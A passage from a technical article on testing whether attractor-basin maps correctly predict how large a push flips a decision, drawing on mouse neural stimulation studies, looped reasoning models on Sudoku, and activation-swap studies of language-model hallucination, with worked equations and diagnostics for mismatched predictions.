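Here s = x + 10y again follows ds/dt = s − s³. The attractors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The settled states differ only in x, so y would count as a residual direction. From (1, 0), the crossing size is 1 along x but only 0.1 along y. A push of −0.15 on y leaves x unchanged at first, but then drives x down at about 1.9 per unit of time, and the state ends at (−1, 0).

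Similarly, activity in one direction in the fitted networks feeds activity in another without an equal influence in return, so a small deviation can grow before the state settles. Such interactions are called non-normal. On an index of this asymmetry from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), the fitted networks averaged 0.78.

The experiment by Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues comes close to a crossing test, but they report flip rates without predicting how large a push would cross the boundary in each direction. An analyst could calculate the boundary and make that prediction, because they know every weight of their network and it receives no input during the delay. Each pulse lasts two and a half times the units' time constant of 40 milliseconds, so the analyst would have to treat the state at the end of the pulse as the displaced state.

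Qian and Pehlevan's networks showed the same pattern when training favoured low activity, although they had to match only the average activity along the choice direction rather than the activity of each neuron. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on copying every neuron, which makes it less likely to be an accident of one fit.

### Which neurons to stimulate

Because light acts on neurons rather than on directions in activity space, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues also disturbed small groups of units. They kept the overall size of the input constant while varying the number of units that received it. Disturbing the 20 to 30 units (fewer than 1% of the total) most closely aligned with an influential residual direction flipped the choice. Disturbing the units most closely aligned with the choice direction reduced the difference between left and right trials, but the difference returned once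 the input stopped.

In normal activity, the choice units fired at about 14 spikes per second during the delay, and their rates differed by 15 spikes per second between left and right trials. The residual units fired at about 4 spikes per second, and their rates differed by 0.3. An experimenter trying to flip the choice would therefore pick the wrong neurons by selecting those that best predict it.

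Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues report that this prediction agrees with an earlier experiment that used light to stimulate chosen neurons in mice. In that experiment, weakly selective activity had more influence than activity along the choice direction. The agreement covers which neurons matter but not how strong the stimulation must be.

Adding the thalamus to the model gave similar results. Pushes along its choice direction did little, while pushes along some of its residual directions disrupted the choice signal in the cortex.

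### Errors without a push

Mice sometimes choose wrongly without any stimulation, but these errors may not be natural crossings. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted a second model to a session with 102 simultaneously recorded neurons, giving each trial its own small, constant input. These inputs distinguished correct trials from errors with more than 90% accuracy. Changing the inputs along the direction that separated correct trials from errors turned left trials into right trials and vice versa. An equally large input along the coding directions alone didn't reliably produce errors, so the residual part of the input was again necessary.

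A constant input shifts the attractors and the boundary between them, rather than displacing the state once. In dx/dt = x − x³ + b, changing b from 0 to −0.1 moves the boundary from 0 to about 0.10. A trial that starts at 0.05 then ends at the negative attractor without any separate push. If b falls below about −0.385, the positive attractor disappears.

Both mechanisms produce the same wrong lick, but they lead to different predictions. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues suggest that the constant inputs represent slow influences from unrecorded areas or from chemical signals that change how neurons respond. If these influences move the boundary from trial to trial, the size of push needed to cross it in one trial won't exactly match the size needed in the next. A map of the average trial would then describe the two attractors correctly but mispredict many individual flips.

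### Returning to a line of stable states

A circuit can have attractors without having a boundary between decisions. In a line attractor, the stable states form a continuous line. A push off the line fades, while a push along it moves the state to another stable point, where it stays. For example, in the system dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = −y, the line is the x axis. The final value of x changes smoothly with the size of the push, without a sudden switch between outcomes.

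Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested for such a line among neurons involved in aggression in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. They recorded these neurons while male mice with their heads held still watched other mice fight. A model fitted to the recordings had one slow direction, along the line, and one faster direction across it. The researchers then removed the other mice and used light to activate five neurons at a time, choosing those that contributed most to one direction or the other.

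In eight mice, the activity rose further with each pulse to the slow-direction neurons and hadn't returned to its starting level 20 seconds later. The rise levelled off after the third pulse, which suggests that the line has a limited length. In seven mice, activating the faster-direction neurons moved the state off the line, and it then returned close to where it had been.

To rule out a single resting state, Vinograd and colleagues used one kind of pulse to move the state along the line, then the other to push it off. The state returned to its new position rather than the original one, so more than one point on the line attracts nearby states. A model fitted before the stimulation had predicted which pulses would have lasting effects and which effects would fade. The frontal-cortex work lacks such predictions, but the model did not predict how large a push is needed to cross a basin boundary.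 The stimulation also produced no obvious change in the animals' behaviour, so the experiments can't show that moving along the line changes what a mouse does.

Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, ran a related test in three freely moving female mice by briefly inhibiting the circuit with light during mating. The activity left the line attractor while the light was on, then returned to the nearest stable point. Their model correctly predicted this return, although it was fitted without data from the periods of inhibition or the 20 seconds after each one.

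The line attractor is only approximate. Across 15 mice, the fitted time constants averaged about 111 seconds along the line and 25 seconds in the next slowest direction. At those rates, 83% of a push along the line would remain after 20 seconds, compared with 44% of a push in the other direction. Because a push along the line also decays, every nearby state eventually returns to the same place, so the system has one basin with a slow direction.

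*Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* (Sylwestrak, Jo and colleagues, 2022) also reports evidence from light stimulation for a line attractor in the habenula, another small structure deep in the brain. Some cells there keep track of recent rewards. Evidence that activity returns after a push is of the same kind as the recoveries in ALM. Only the switches to the other choice in ALM bear on whether there is a boundary.

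Liu and colleagues also found that the line attractor depends on hormones and disappears during the non-receptive phases of the female's reproductive cycle. A landscape map of this circuit would therefore be valid for only part of the cycle. If an experimenter recorded on one day and stimulated on another, a map that was accurate when recorded could fail because the circuit had changed.

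## Do the tests carry over to looped reasoning models and language models?

A crossing test needs a repeated update, a fixed input and a state that the analyst can set. Looped reasoning models meet these conditions while they work on a single problem. In one such model, researchers have found both correct and incorrect resting states for the same puzzle, but they have not yet predicted how large a push would change the answer. The test is much harder to apply to ordinary text generation because every new word changes the input. Claims about basins in text generation rest mostly on cases where a push flipped the output but nobody had predicted how large a push was needed.

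### A latent state and a fixed problem

A looped reasoning model passes a large array of numbers, its latent state, through the same block of layers again and again. The latent state is the hidden state of the earlier sections. If x is the encoded problem, such as an unfinished Sudoku grid, and z is the latent state, one loop is

z(t+1) = F(z(t), x)

An output layer then decodes z into an answer. According to *Solve the Loop* (2026), standard looped language models do this after a set number of loops, or as soon as a confidence estimate from an extra output is high enough.

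The equation has the same form as the one for recurrent networks, and x stays constant throughout. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) also treats the loop as a deterministic map with fixed points that may or may not be stable. The analyst has all the weights, can set z to any value, and can switch off the stopping rule so the model keeps running.

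The state settles in some models but not in others. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) measured the distance between the state at each loop and the state after 128 loops in four models. Huginn-0125, Parcae and a version of Llama retrofitted with a loop quickly got close to their 128-loop state, but Ouro kept drifting. Ouro's answer may therefore depend on when the loop stops. A push could still change that answer, but a sharp change would not by itself show that Ouro has a basin boundary, because the linear chain described earlier has none and flipped just as sharply at a fixed readout time.

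Even at a fixed point, a looped model's hidden state changes from layer to layer within each loop and returns to the same values one loop later. The analyst therefore has to compare states at the same layer from one loop to the next, or a settled model will appear to be still changing.

### Correct and spurious fixed points

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small looped network, on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, of which it solves 55%. Each run starts from the same state and by default lasts 16 rounds, called segments. The state has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part resets to a fixed value at the start of every segment, so an analyst would have to displace the slow part, which alone carries information forward.

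Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single hard puzzle, the error usually drops a little, stays level for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never falls further. Ren and Liu plotted the latent states and saw that during the level stretch, the state often lingered around one point, which decoded to a wrong answer. They call such points spurious fixed points.

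For one puzzle that HRM solves after a delay, Ren and Liu started the model from many states on the plane of the first two principal components. When the model started closer to the correct fixed point, it reached that point in one or two segments. When it started closer to the spurious fixed point, it stayed nearby for a large and variable number of segments, and in some runs it never left. A clear line separated the two groups of starting states. Ren and Liu report that this pattern is very common among such puzzles, although they plot only one example.

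The update rule is the same in every segment, so starting the model from a chosen state is equivalent to displacing it to that state midway. The experiment therefore has most of the parts of a crossing test. It lacks a prediction made in advance, but Ren and Liu's description supplies one. They write that the state is consistently attracted to the closer of the two points, which amounts to a landscape map with a flat boundary halfway between them. Let D be the distance between the points, and let θ be the angle between a push from the spurious point and the line to the correct one. On this map the crossing size is

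L = D/(2·cos θ)

A push straight toward the correct point should cross the boundary after half the distance D, and a push 60° off that direction should cross it after the full distance.

Ren and Liu did not test these sizes, and one of their remarks suggests that the map would fail outside the plane they plotted. They had tried to free the model from spurious points by pushing the latent state in arbitrary directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an arbitrary direction is nearly at right angles to the line between the two points, so the map predicts that the state would return to the spurious one. Instead, the pushes typically destroyed the coherence of the state and made the model unstable. A few pushes helped the model solve a puzzle it had failed before, but Ren and Liu found no way to do this consistently.

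Changing the puzzle worked better. Renaming the digits produces an equivalent puzzle that HRM processes as a new input. With nine renamed copies and a majority vote, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. Renaming changes x, and with it the whole landscape, so it isn't a displacement of the hidden state. But the result shows that HRM can often solve an equivalent form of a puzzle it otherwise gets stuck on.

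### Trapped for a while, or for good

HRM's update is deterministic, so a state that eventually leaves the spurious point was never in that point's basin of attraction. The line in Ren and Liu's plot is therefore a basin boundary only where starting states beyond it never reach the correct answer; elsewhere, it separates states that reach the answer quickly from those that reach it slowly.

A small change to the one-variable system from the first section produces the same picture with a single attractor:

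dx/dt = x − x³ + 0.39

The added constant is just large enough to remove the negative attractor. Near x = −0.58, where the attractor disappeared, the state moves at a speed of only 0.005. A run that starts at 0 reaches 0.9 in about 1.4 units of time, while one that starts at −1 takes about 33. An analyst who stopped every run after 20 units would see the starting states split into two groups and might conclude that there were two basins, even though every run eventually ends at the same place.

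Running the model for longer would help distinguish these cases, though no finite run can prove that a state is permanently trapped. If the spurious point is a fixed point of F, linearising F there is a more decisive test, because it shows whether the point is an attractor with its own basin or a saddle that a lingering state will normally leave.

Ren and Liu also suggest why spurious points exist. They count the surplus repeats of digits across the rows, columns and boxes of the decoded grid. This count is at a shallow minimum at the spurious point. Along the line from there to the correct point, it rises slightly and then drops to zero. The top of that rise could serve as a predicted boundary, independent of the test because calculating it doesn't require running the model forwards. The prediction would be reliable only if HRM generally lowers the count as it runs, which Ren and Liu say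 would be premature to claim.

The correct answer isn't always a resting state either. Given a puzzle with only one row or one cell missing, HRM stayed at the correct solution only about 75% of the time and otherwise overwrote it. Ren and Liu trace this to training on hard puzzles alone. The drift disappeared after they added partly solved copies of the training puzzles. An analyst therefore has to check that the undisturbed run keeps its answer before attributing a changed answer to a displacement.

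### Training can remove the wrong attractors

*Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training the same looped architecture. The network predicts a full solution and takes that prediction as input to the next loop. Conventional training gives it only predictions made in a single pass, but at test time it has to work from predictions it has already revised many times.

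With conventional training, the model solved 32.6% of hard Sudoku puzzles. As it looped, its predictions changed less and less but moved further from the correct solution, so it was converging on wrong answers. The size of the change between loops did not indicate whether a prediction was correct. When Helbling and colleagues trained the model on predictions from its own repeated loops, the solve rate rose to 99.2%, and it converged almost only on correct solutions.

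They interpret this as the removal of spurious fixed points, which a crossing test could check. If the conventionally trained model has several attractors, moderate pushes should change its final answer. A push may delay the retrained model's final answer but should never change it if that model has only one attractor for each puzzle. The test would have to hold fixed a second, noisy array that the model also reads and that normally changes as it works. Helbling and colleagues make the same simplification when they describe the loop as a search for a fixed point.

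### Slices of starting states

Many small differences in starting state may affect only how long a model takes. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive four looped models are to their starting state: Equilibrium Reasoners on Sudoku, Fixed-Point Reasoning Models on mazes, Parcae on arithmetic puzzles, and the Tiny Recursive Model on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

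The latent space is far too large to explore in full. For the Sudoku model it has 97 × 512, or 49,664, dimensions. Lai and colleagues therefore sampled flat slices of it. They chose a random base state z₀ and two random directions u and v at right angles to each other, and started the model from every point of a grid

z = z₀ + a·u + b·v

For their statistics, they used grids of 200 × 200 points, so each slice required 40,000 runs on the same puzzle. For each run, they recorded how many loops it took for the decoded answer to stop changing. They also turned off the random noise that the Equilibrium Reasoner normally adds, which made its update deterministic.

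On hard puzzles, neighbouring starts often needed very different numbers of loops, and the pattern remained intricate under magnification. To measure this, Lai and colleagues used basin entropy. They divided each slice into small boxes and calculated for each box

−Σ p_i·ln p_i

where p_i is the share of starts in the box that took i loops. The basin entropy is the average over all boxes. A box in which every start takes the same time contributes 0, and one split evenly between two settling times contributes 0.69.

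Across the models, basin entropy rose with the average number of loops, which Lai and colleagues take as a measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Each pairing of model and task had at least 300 usable slices. Some of this correlation would appear even without fractals, because slow puzzles can have a wider range of settling times. The entropy is 0.69 if settling times in a box are spread evenly over two values, and 3.0 if they are spread evenly over 20. The magnified slices are better evidence of fractal structure, because a steep but smooth pattern would flatten out under magnification.

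The runs that took longest had passed close to saddles. When Lai and colleagues decoded the latent state there, they found nearly correct answers, such as mazes with a path into a dead end and Sudoku grids with a repeated digit. A state can stay near one saddle for a while, move away, and then come close to another. Two runs that start from almost identical states can leave the same saddle on different sides, take different routes, and still reach the same solution.

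These "basins" group starting states by settling time, not by final answer, so they aren't basins of attraction in the sense used so far. Lai and colleagues also left out every slice in which fewer than 90% of starts reached the model's final solution. That makes sense for a study of delays, but a crossing test of competing answers would be most useful in the excluded slices. The results don't establish whether the boundaries between different answers are fractal too.

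A smaller experiment shows how a model with several stable answers can develop into one with a single answer. Lai and colleagues trained a miniature looped model to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, where every number is 0, 1 or 2, giving 3⁸ (6,561) candidate solutions. Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong, and settling times varied without any fractal pattern. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points became saddles, runs began to converge on the correct solution, and the fractal pattern appeared. The early model would suit a test of answer flips, whereas for the fully trained model a correct map would predict changes in timing but almost no flips.

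*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) studied looped models whose latent states oscillate, and displaced the initial state along the oscillating directions. A local model closely predicted both the latent state's response and the change in settling time. Like a crossing test, this experiment displaces a state and checks a quantitative prediction, but the prediction concerns when the model finishes, not which answer it gives.

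### What a fractal boundary does to the test

Suppose that the boundary between two answers were fractal. As described earlier, the fraction f of states whose outcome is uncertain then shrinks only slowly as the analyst reduces the error ε in the state:

f(ε) ∝ ε^α

Here α is less than 1, the value for a smooth boundary. In a two-dimensional slice the boundary has dimension 2 − α, so α = 0.1 gives a dimension of 1.9, close to the slice's own dimension of 2. A tenfold gain in precision then multiplies the uncertain fraction by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which removes only about a fifth of the uncertain states. The table starts from a precision at which half of all outcomes are uncertain.

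| Gain in precision | Still uncertain, smooth boundary (α = 1) | Still uncertain, fractal boundary (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 5% | 40% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.00005% | 13% |

An error in the map has the same effect as an error in the state. A map with the right attractors but a boundary misplaced by 0.01 would mispredict a few of the pushes that end near a smooth boundary, but a large share of those that end anywhere near a fractal one. If the boundary is fractal, making the map ten times more accurate would hardly raise the score. Even a very good map would score low, so a low score would be weak evidence against the attractor explanation.

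Crossing size also stops being meaningful when the basin boundary is fractal. A push in a fixed direction crosses such a boundary many times, and the length at which it first crosses can change greatly with a slight change in the base state. The analyst can still predict what share of pushes of a given length will flip the answer, averaged over a small region of base states. Deep inside a basin, away from the fractal boundary, the analyst can also use the map to predict that pushes below a certain length never flip the answer.

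Lai and colleagues calculated α for settling times by checking how often two starts between one and five grid points apart took different numbers of loops. That range is narrow, so they also magnified slices. Some models stayed equally complex at every scale. Others produced slim fractals, whose dimension falls as the resolution increases, until the boundary looks like an ordinary curve. A slim fractal is a much smaller obstacle to a crossing test, because α approaches 1 at fine scales and extra precision then helps. Lai and colleagues expect most reasoning models to be of a related kind, because their tendency to settle on fixed answers acts like friction.

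### Each new word changes the input

A standard language model has no latent loop. It passes the text through its layers once and assigns a probability to every next token, which is a word or part of a word. It then samples one token, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. The layers all have different weights, so passing through them doesn't repeat the same update. The model repeats only the step from one text to a slightly longer one.

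When a language model generates text, its full hidden state is all the text so far, plus any activations the model has stored for it. Researchers who look for basins usually examine the activations at one layer and one position. For those activations, each sampled token is a new input that changes the update rule, so a basin map made for a fixed input would not cover the next step.

The text also acts as a memory. Once a model has written the name of a city, that name stays in the text and influences everything after it. This resembles the passive store from the first section, which keeps whatever value it holds and has no attractors. The choice of a token can still flip as sharply as a crossing. Suppose that the model always picks the most probable token, that h is the final activation, and that w_A and w_B are the output weights for two competing tokens. Leaving aside the normalisation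 that many models apply just before the output, the choice changes where

(w_A − w_B)·h = 0

The surface where one token overtakes another is flat, so the push needed to reach it follows from the same formula as for a linearised saddle. An analyst could predict these flips almost perfectly, but the result would show only where one token overtakes another. Evidence of a basin would require the later text to return to the original answer after a small push and stay with the new answer after a larger one.

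### Swapped activations and false answers

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, claims that false answers form a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers, and labeled completions as correct or hallucinated (fluent but false) by checking for listed words. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two completions of each kind. For example, it sometimes correctly named Naypyidaw as the capital of Myanmar and sometimes named Yangon.

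Correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt start from identical activations and differ from the first generated token onwards. Akarlar takes this as a sign that the starting state lies close to a basin boundary. But the runs would diverge in any language model, because after the first token the model is processing different text in each run. Akarlar acknowledges this limitation.

In the main experiment, Akarlar stopped a run at one generation step, replaced the activation at one layer with the activation from a run of the other kind (correct or hallucinated), and let the model continue. There were 24 trials at each layer, from eight prompts. Putting a hallucinated activation into a correct run had the most effect at layer 20, where it made the output false in 87.5% of trials. The reverse swap worked best at layer 24, where it made the output correct in 33.3% of trials.

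Each figure is the best among 28 layers, and the averages over all layers are 68.5% and 16.0%. If every layer had a true corruption rate of 68.5%, rates measured over 24 trials would have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, and the highest of 28 such rates would average about 88% by chance. So the results do not show that layer 20 is special. When a later experiment repeated the swap at the same layer and step, the corruption rate was 58.3%. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials for each condition.

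The controls apply only to the swaps meant to correct a false answer:

| What went into the hallucinated run | Runs that became correct |
|---|---|
| Activation from a correct run of the same prompt, best result | 33.3% |
| Activation from a correct run of a different prompt | 12.5% |
| Activation from another hallucinated run of the same prompt | 12.5% |
| Nothing (the prompt sampled afresh) | 10.4% |

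These are the right kinds of control, and the best result is well above all three. But the average over all layers, 16.0%, is only 5.6 points above fresh sampling, and the standard error of the fresh-sampling rate alone is 4.4 points.

The corruption experiments have no such controls, although the claim of asymmetry depends on them. Akarlar compares the corruption rates with the 10.4% of fresh samples that were correct, but should compare them with how often a run becomes false without the swap. About 90% of the fresh samples were false or unclassifiable, so a swap that only made the model resample its answer could corrupt most correct runs and rescue few false ones, which is the reported asymmetry. Across all 27 mixed prompts, 55% of ordinary samples were hallucinations and 32% were correct. The missing control is to put an activation from one correct run into another correct run of the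 same prompt and count how many become false.

Akarlar also swapped activations at several steps in a row. The correction rate rose from 12.5% with one step to 33.3% with four, which Akarlar interprets as the effort needed to escape a deep basin. But four swaps also copy four times as much of the correct run into the false one, so the rise could occur without a basin. Repeated swaps also aren't displacements in the sense used here, because the model doesn't run unaided after the first swap.

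### Did anyone predict the boundary?

Akarlar inferred the basin boundary from the flips. Each swap moves the activation by the difference between two runs, so that difference determines how far it moves. Akarlar didn't vary the distance and had no map of the basins to predict which swaps should succeed. Akarlar took a 67% failure rate in one direction and an 87.5% success rate in the other as evidence that one basin is deep and the other shallow, but almost any pair of rates would have been interpreted in a similar way.

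Similarly, Akarlar had earlier found a direction in the activations that distinguished hallucinated from correct runs with about 80% accuracy, but removing it did not prevent hallucinations. Akarlar attributes this to a curved basin boundary, which a push along one direction doesn't cross. That may be true, but nobody has specified where the boundary is, so the explanation is compatible with any outcome.

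The result closest to an advance prediction came from a simple linear model that used the activations at the end of each prompt, before any text was generated, to predict how often the prompt would lead to hallucinations. The predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual rates, mostly because the model could tell types of prompt apart. Within single types, the correlation was −0.05 for prompts about invented things, −0.20 for prompts with a false premise and 0.45 for factual prompts, and none of these was statistically significant. The activations therefore mainly indicate the type of prompt, not where a boundary lies for a given prompt.

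Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, do state a boundary in advance. They define a hallucination basin as a ball of radius r around a central activation μ, which they calculate from training data and then freeze. They move a factual activation h towards the centre in steps:

h_α = (1 − α)·h + α·μ

where α runs from 0 to 1. This varies the length of the push, as a crossing test should. If D is the distance from h to μ, the activation enters the ball at

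α = 1 − r/D

With D = 10 and r = 3, that is at α = 0.7. Hallucinations should be rare below this value and common above it.

Cherukuri and Varshney do not make that comparison. They report that the probability of hallucination rises with α, and that pushes towards the centre raise it more than pushes in a random direction or at right angles. Unless they state otherwise, the probabilities come from a classifier they trained to separate factual from hallucinated activations. Such a classifier will nearly always give a rising probability along a line from one group to the centre of the other, regardless of what the language model would write next. They also applied pushes while the model was generating text, but only for five prompts.

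The proof that activations in the ball stay trapped assumes that each layer pulls them closer to the centre, which is what a test would have to show. The evidence that the two groups are separate also varies by task. On one question-answering dataset, distance to the two centres separated the groups perfectly in three of the models, but at layer 1 or layer 3. These layers are so early that the difference may reflect the wording of the text rather than a state the model has settled into. On summaries, the separation ranged from chance to moderate.

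Repetition is a more natural place to look for an attractor in generated text, because a model that repeats a passage returns to nearly the same condition each time. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) studied reasoning models that get stuck in such loops. Their activations entered a distinct, rigid pattern, which the paper calls a "semantic attractor", before the wording began to repeat exactly. An analyst could turn this observation into a test by choosing the most probable token at every step, displacing the activations shortly before the loop begins, and comparing the predicted size of the displacement needed to escape the loop with the observed size.

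Any such test needs to measure how often the outcome changes with no injection and to distinguish a brief escape from a lasting one, as Kaplanski did in the text-injection experiment described earlier. When the loop kept only its most recent 12,000 characters, injections of 400 tokens drove about 36% of runs out of their starting cluster and left them outside it at the end. Only about 16% were still in the particular cluster that the injection had put them in. A score like Akarlar's, which looks for certain words in a completion, can't distinguish a lasting change of answer from a brief one, such as when a model names the wrong city and corrects itself a sentence later.

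## What does a mismatch between predicted and observed flips reveal?

If a push flips a decision when the map predicts it won't, or fails to flip one when the map predicts it will, the map or the test is wrong. The map may be approximate, with the right attractors and variables but a slightly misplaced boundary, or it may be mis-specified, meaning that it omits or wrongly includes an attractor, a variable or a dependence on the input. Refining the map and repeating the test helps to distinguish the two, because refinement reduces the errors of an approximate map but does little for a mis-specified one. The pattern of the errors also often indicates the cause.

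### Errors that shrink with refinement

Linearising at a saddle gives a flat boundary, so its predictions go wrong where the true boundary curves. Take this system, where s stands for x − 0.5y²:

dx/dt = s − s³ − y²

dy/dt = −y

Here s follows ds/dt = s − s³, as in earlier examples. The attractors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the true boundary is the curve x = 0.5y². The squared and cubed terms are negligible close to the saddle at (0, 0), so linearising there gives the boundary x = 0.

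The gap between the two boundaries, measured along x, is 0.02 at y = 0.2 and 0.5 at y = 1. The gap grows with the square of the distance from the saddle, so it is 25 times as large at five times the distance. For a push straight along x, the linearised map predicts a crossing size of 1 from both (1, 0.2) and (1, 1), but the observed sizes are 0.98 and 0.5.

The analyst can refine the map by letting the boundary curve, writing it as x = a·y² with a unknown. A state on the boundary stays on it, so x must change at the rate 2ay·dy/dt, which is −2ay². If we ignore higher powers of y, the equation for x gives a rate of (a − 1.5)y². Setting the two rates equal gives a = 0.5. This one correction removes the whole error here, but in most systems it would leave a smaller error that grows with the cube of the distance or faster.

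A map learned from simulations needs more data. *Generative Learning of Separatrices* recommends refining the map in rounds, each time running new simulations from states near the estimated boundary. It also suggests checking that these runs take a long time to settle, as they should if the boundary is nearby.

### Errors that remain

The two-variable worked example has its boundary at x + 2y = 0. An analyst who doesn't know that y matters might draw a map using x alone, with the boundary at x = 0. A push from (1, 0) to (0.73, −0.54) flips the decision, although the map predicts no flip because x is still positive. A push to (−0.2, 0.3) makes x negative, so the map predicts a flip, but x + 2y is 0.4 and the state returns to (1, 0).

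Moving the boundary can't correct both errors, because a threshold on x would have to be above 0.73 to predict the outcome of the first push correctly and below −0.2 to predict the second.

The table compares the size of the error, again measured along x, in the two examples.

| y | Curved boundary, linearised map | Straight boundary, map without y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
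| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Both maps make large errors far from the saddle, so the analyst can't tell from those errors which problem is present, but can by testing closer to the saddle. Suppose the analyst displaces the state to random points around the saddle, with x and y varying independently and with the same standard deviation. The linearised map gets about 2% of the outcomes wrong when the standard deviation is 0.1 and about 0.2% wrong when it is 0.01. The map without y gets 35% wrong in both cases, and even a classifier trained on unlimited data would do no better if x were its only input.

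Persistent prediction errors can come from a missing variable or from a fractal boundary, since even a correct map of a fractal boundary improves very slowly. To distinguish the two, the analyst has to add the suspected variable and see whether the errors disappear.

To find which variable to add, the analyst can plot the error in crossing size against each variable the map leaves out. In the worked example, a push along x flips the decision at size 1.6 when it starts from (1, 0.3) and at size 0.4 when it starts from (1, −0.3). The map without y predicts 1 in both cases. The error (observed minus predicted) is always 2y, so plotting it against y would give a straight line whose slope is the missing coefficient.

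A basin map can also be checked without extra pushes. Under constant input, an unperturbed run can't cross a separatrix, so a correct map must assign every state along the run to the same basin. The run from (0.73, −0.54) crosses the line x = 0 after 0.64 units of time, so that line can't be a basin boundary.

### Crossings that come early or late

If observed crossing sizes are consistently smaller or consistently larger than predicted, the predicted boundary is probably in the wrong place. Pushing in the opposite direction along the same line, from a base state on the other side, tests for this. If one boundary separates two base states, the crossing sizes from each towards the other must add up to the distance between them. So if the predicted boundary is misplaced, from one side the observed crossing size will be smaller than predicted, and from the other it will be larger by the same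 amount. In the curved example, the linearised map predicts a crossing size of 1 from both (1, 1) and (−1, 1), but the observed sizes are 0.5 and 1.5 respectively.

If pushes from both sides must go past the predicted boundary before the decision flips, moving the boundary can't explain the mismatch. States in the middle keep the network's earlier decision, so the outcome must depend on something the push didn't set, such as memory cells that the analyst left unchanged. Alternatively, the runs may have stopped too soon, with undecided runs counted as unflipped. The analyst can test the first explanation by displacing the full state and the second by running the network for longer.

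If the scoring counts any departure from the original basin as a flip, then seeing flips before the predicted boundary when pushing from either attractor toward the other suggests that a third attractor lies between them.

A one-sided shift may also come from unbalanced data used to train the classifier. *Generative Learning of Separatrices* proposes weighting the classifier's loss to compensate. If the shift persists when the classifier is trained on balanced data, the imbalance did not cause it.

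### Flips to an outcome the map does not list

A run that settles somewhere unexpected suggests that the map lacks an attractor. The system

dx/dt = −x(x² − 0.25)(x² − 1)

has attractors at −1, 0 and +1, with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5. An analyst who had found only the outer two might put a single boundary at 0 and predict a crossing size of 1 from +1. But a push of 0.7 takes x to 0.3, from where it settles at 0. Reaching −1 takes a push of more than 1.5.

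The analyst should first run the network for longer and then linearise it at the new resting point, to check that the state isn't just lingering near a saddle. If the resting point is an attractor, the map should include it and the saddles around it.

The extra attractor may play no role in the task. Training constrains a network's dynamics mainly around the states it visits during training, and a long push can take the hidden state far outside that range. Comparing the length of the push with the spread of normal activity shows how far. If only very long pushes reach the extra attractor, it matters little for ordinary decisions.

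### No flip at any size

When the map predicts a crossing but no push produces one, the most informative follow-up is to set the full hidden state to the map's attractor for the other decision. If the state stays there and returns after small pushes, the attractor exists, and any path to it from the base state must cross a boundary. The analyst can find the crossing by scanning the straight line between the two states. If the state leaves, either the attractor doesn't exist in the network or the map describes the network under a different input.

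The attractor can also be real while the predicted boundary in the tested direction is false. The learned function ψ of Dabholkar and Barak can be zero on a surface that separates no basins, or throughout a whole basin. In the second case, the predicted crossing size is zero from every state in that basin, so an analyst can detect the error by checking that tiny pushes don't cause flips. Because such errors differ between training runs, the analyst can also train several functions and distrust any boundary that appears in only one of them.

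### Flips without a predicted crossing

Unexpected flips can come from a missing variable, as in the worked example, or from an undetected part of the boundary. If they all follow pushes in one direction, ψ may not capture the effect of moving in that direction. If they cluster in one part of the state space, the search may have missed a saddle there.

A piece of boundary can also lie far from any saddle, as Eisenmann and colleagues warn for updates without a unique inverse. The one-variable system from the first section, run in steps of 0.1, is such an update:

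x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) − 0.1·x(t)³

A long enough push away from 0 makes the next step overshoot 0, which flips the decision. The overshoot starts at √11, or about 3.32, where the next step lands exactly on 0. That state is therefore a separate piece of the basin boundary, which linearising at 0 would never reveal. Another piece lies near 4.32, beyond which the decision changes back.

The analyst can detect this by comparing the basin that the map assigns to the displaced state with the basin it assigns to the state one step later. For example, a map with a boundary only at 0 assigns 3.5 to the basin of +1, but one step later the state is at −0.44, which the map assigns to the basin of −1. The analyst then has to look for other states that land on the known boundary one step later.

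Maps traced backwards through a ReLU network can have gaps simply because the algorithm used too few sample points. It moves these points into neighbouring regions and, without enough of them, may never enter some regions. Eisenmann and colleagues suggest adding points until the number of regions reached levels off.

### Scatter near the boundary

Near the predicted boundary, some pushes may flip the decision and others fail, with no obvious pattern. Repeating the same push several times from exactly the same full state shows whether noise is responsible. If the outcome varies, the map should predict the probability of a flip instead of a definite outcome.

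If repeats always agree, the scatter comes from differences between base states. In the worked example, suppose y varies between base states with a standard deviation of 0.1 while x is always 1. The crossing sizes along x then scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which an analyst who recorded only x could mistake for noise. Plotting the errors against other variables would again show that they depend on y. If no variable explains the errors, the analyst should repeat the runs at higher numerical precision to rule out rounding errors before suspecting a fractal boundary.

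### A changed read-out with an unchanged final state

A network's output is a fixed function of its hidden state and, in some networks, the current input, so the same state and input can't give two different outputs. If they appear to, the analyst may have compared only part of the state, or read the output before the network had returned to that state.

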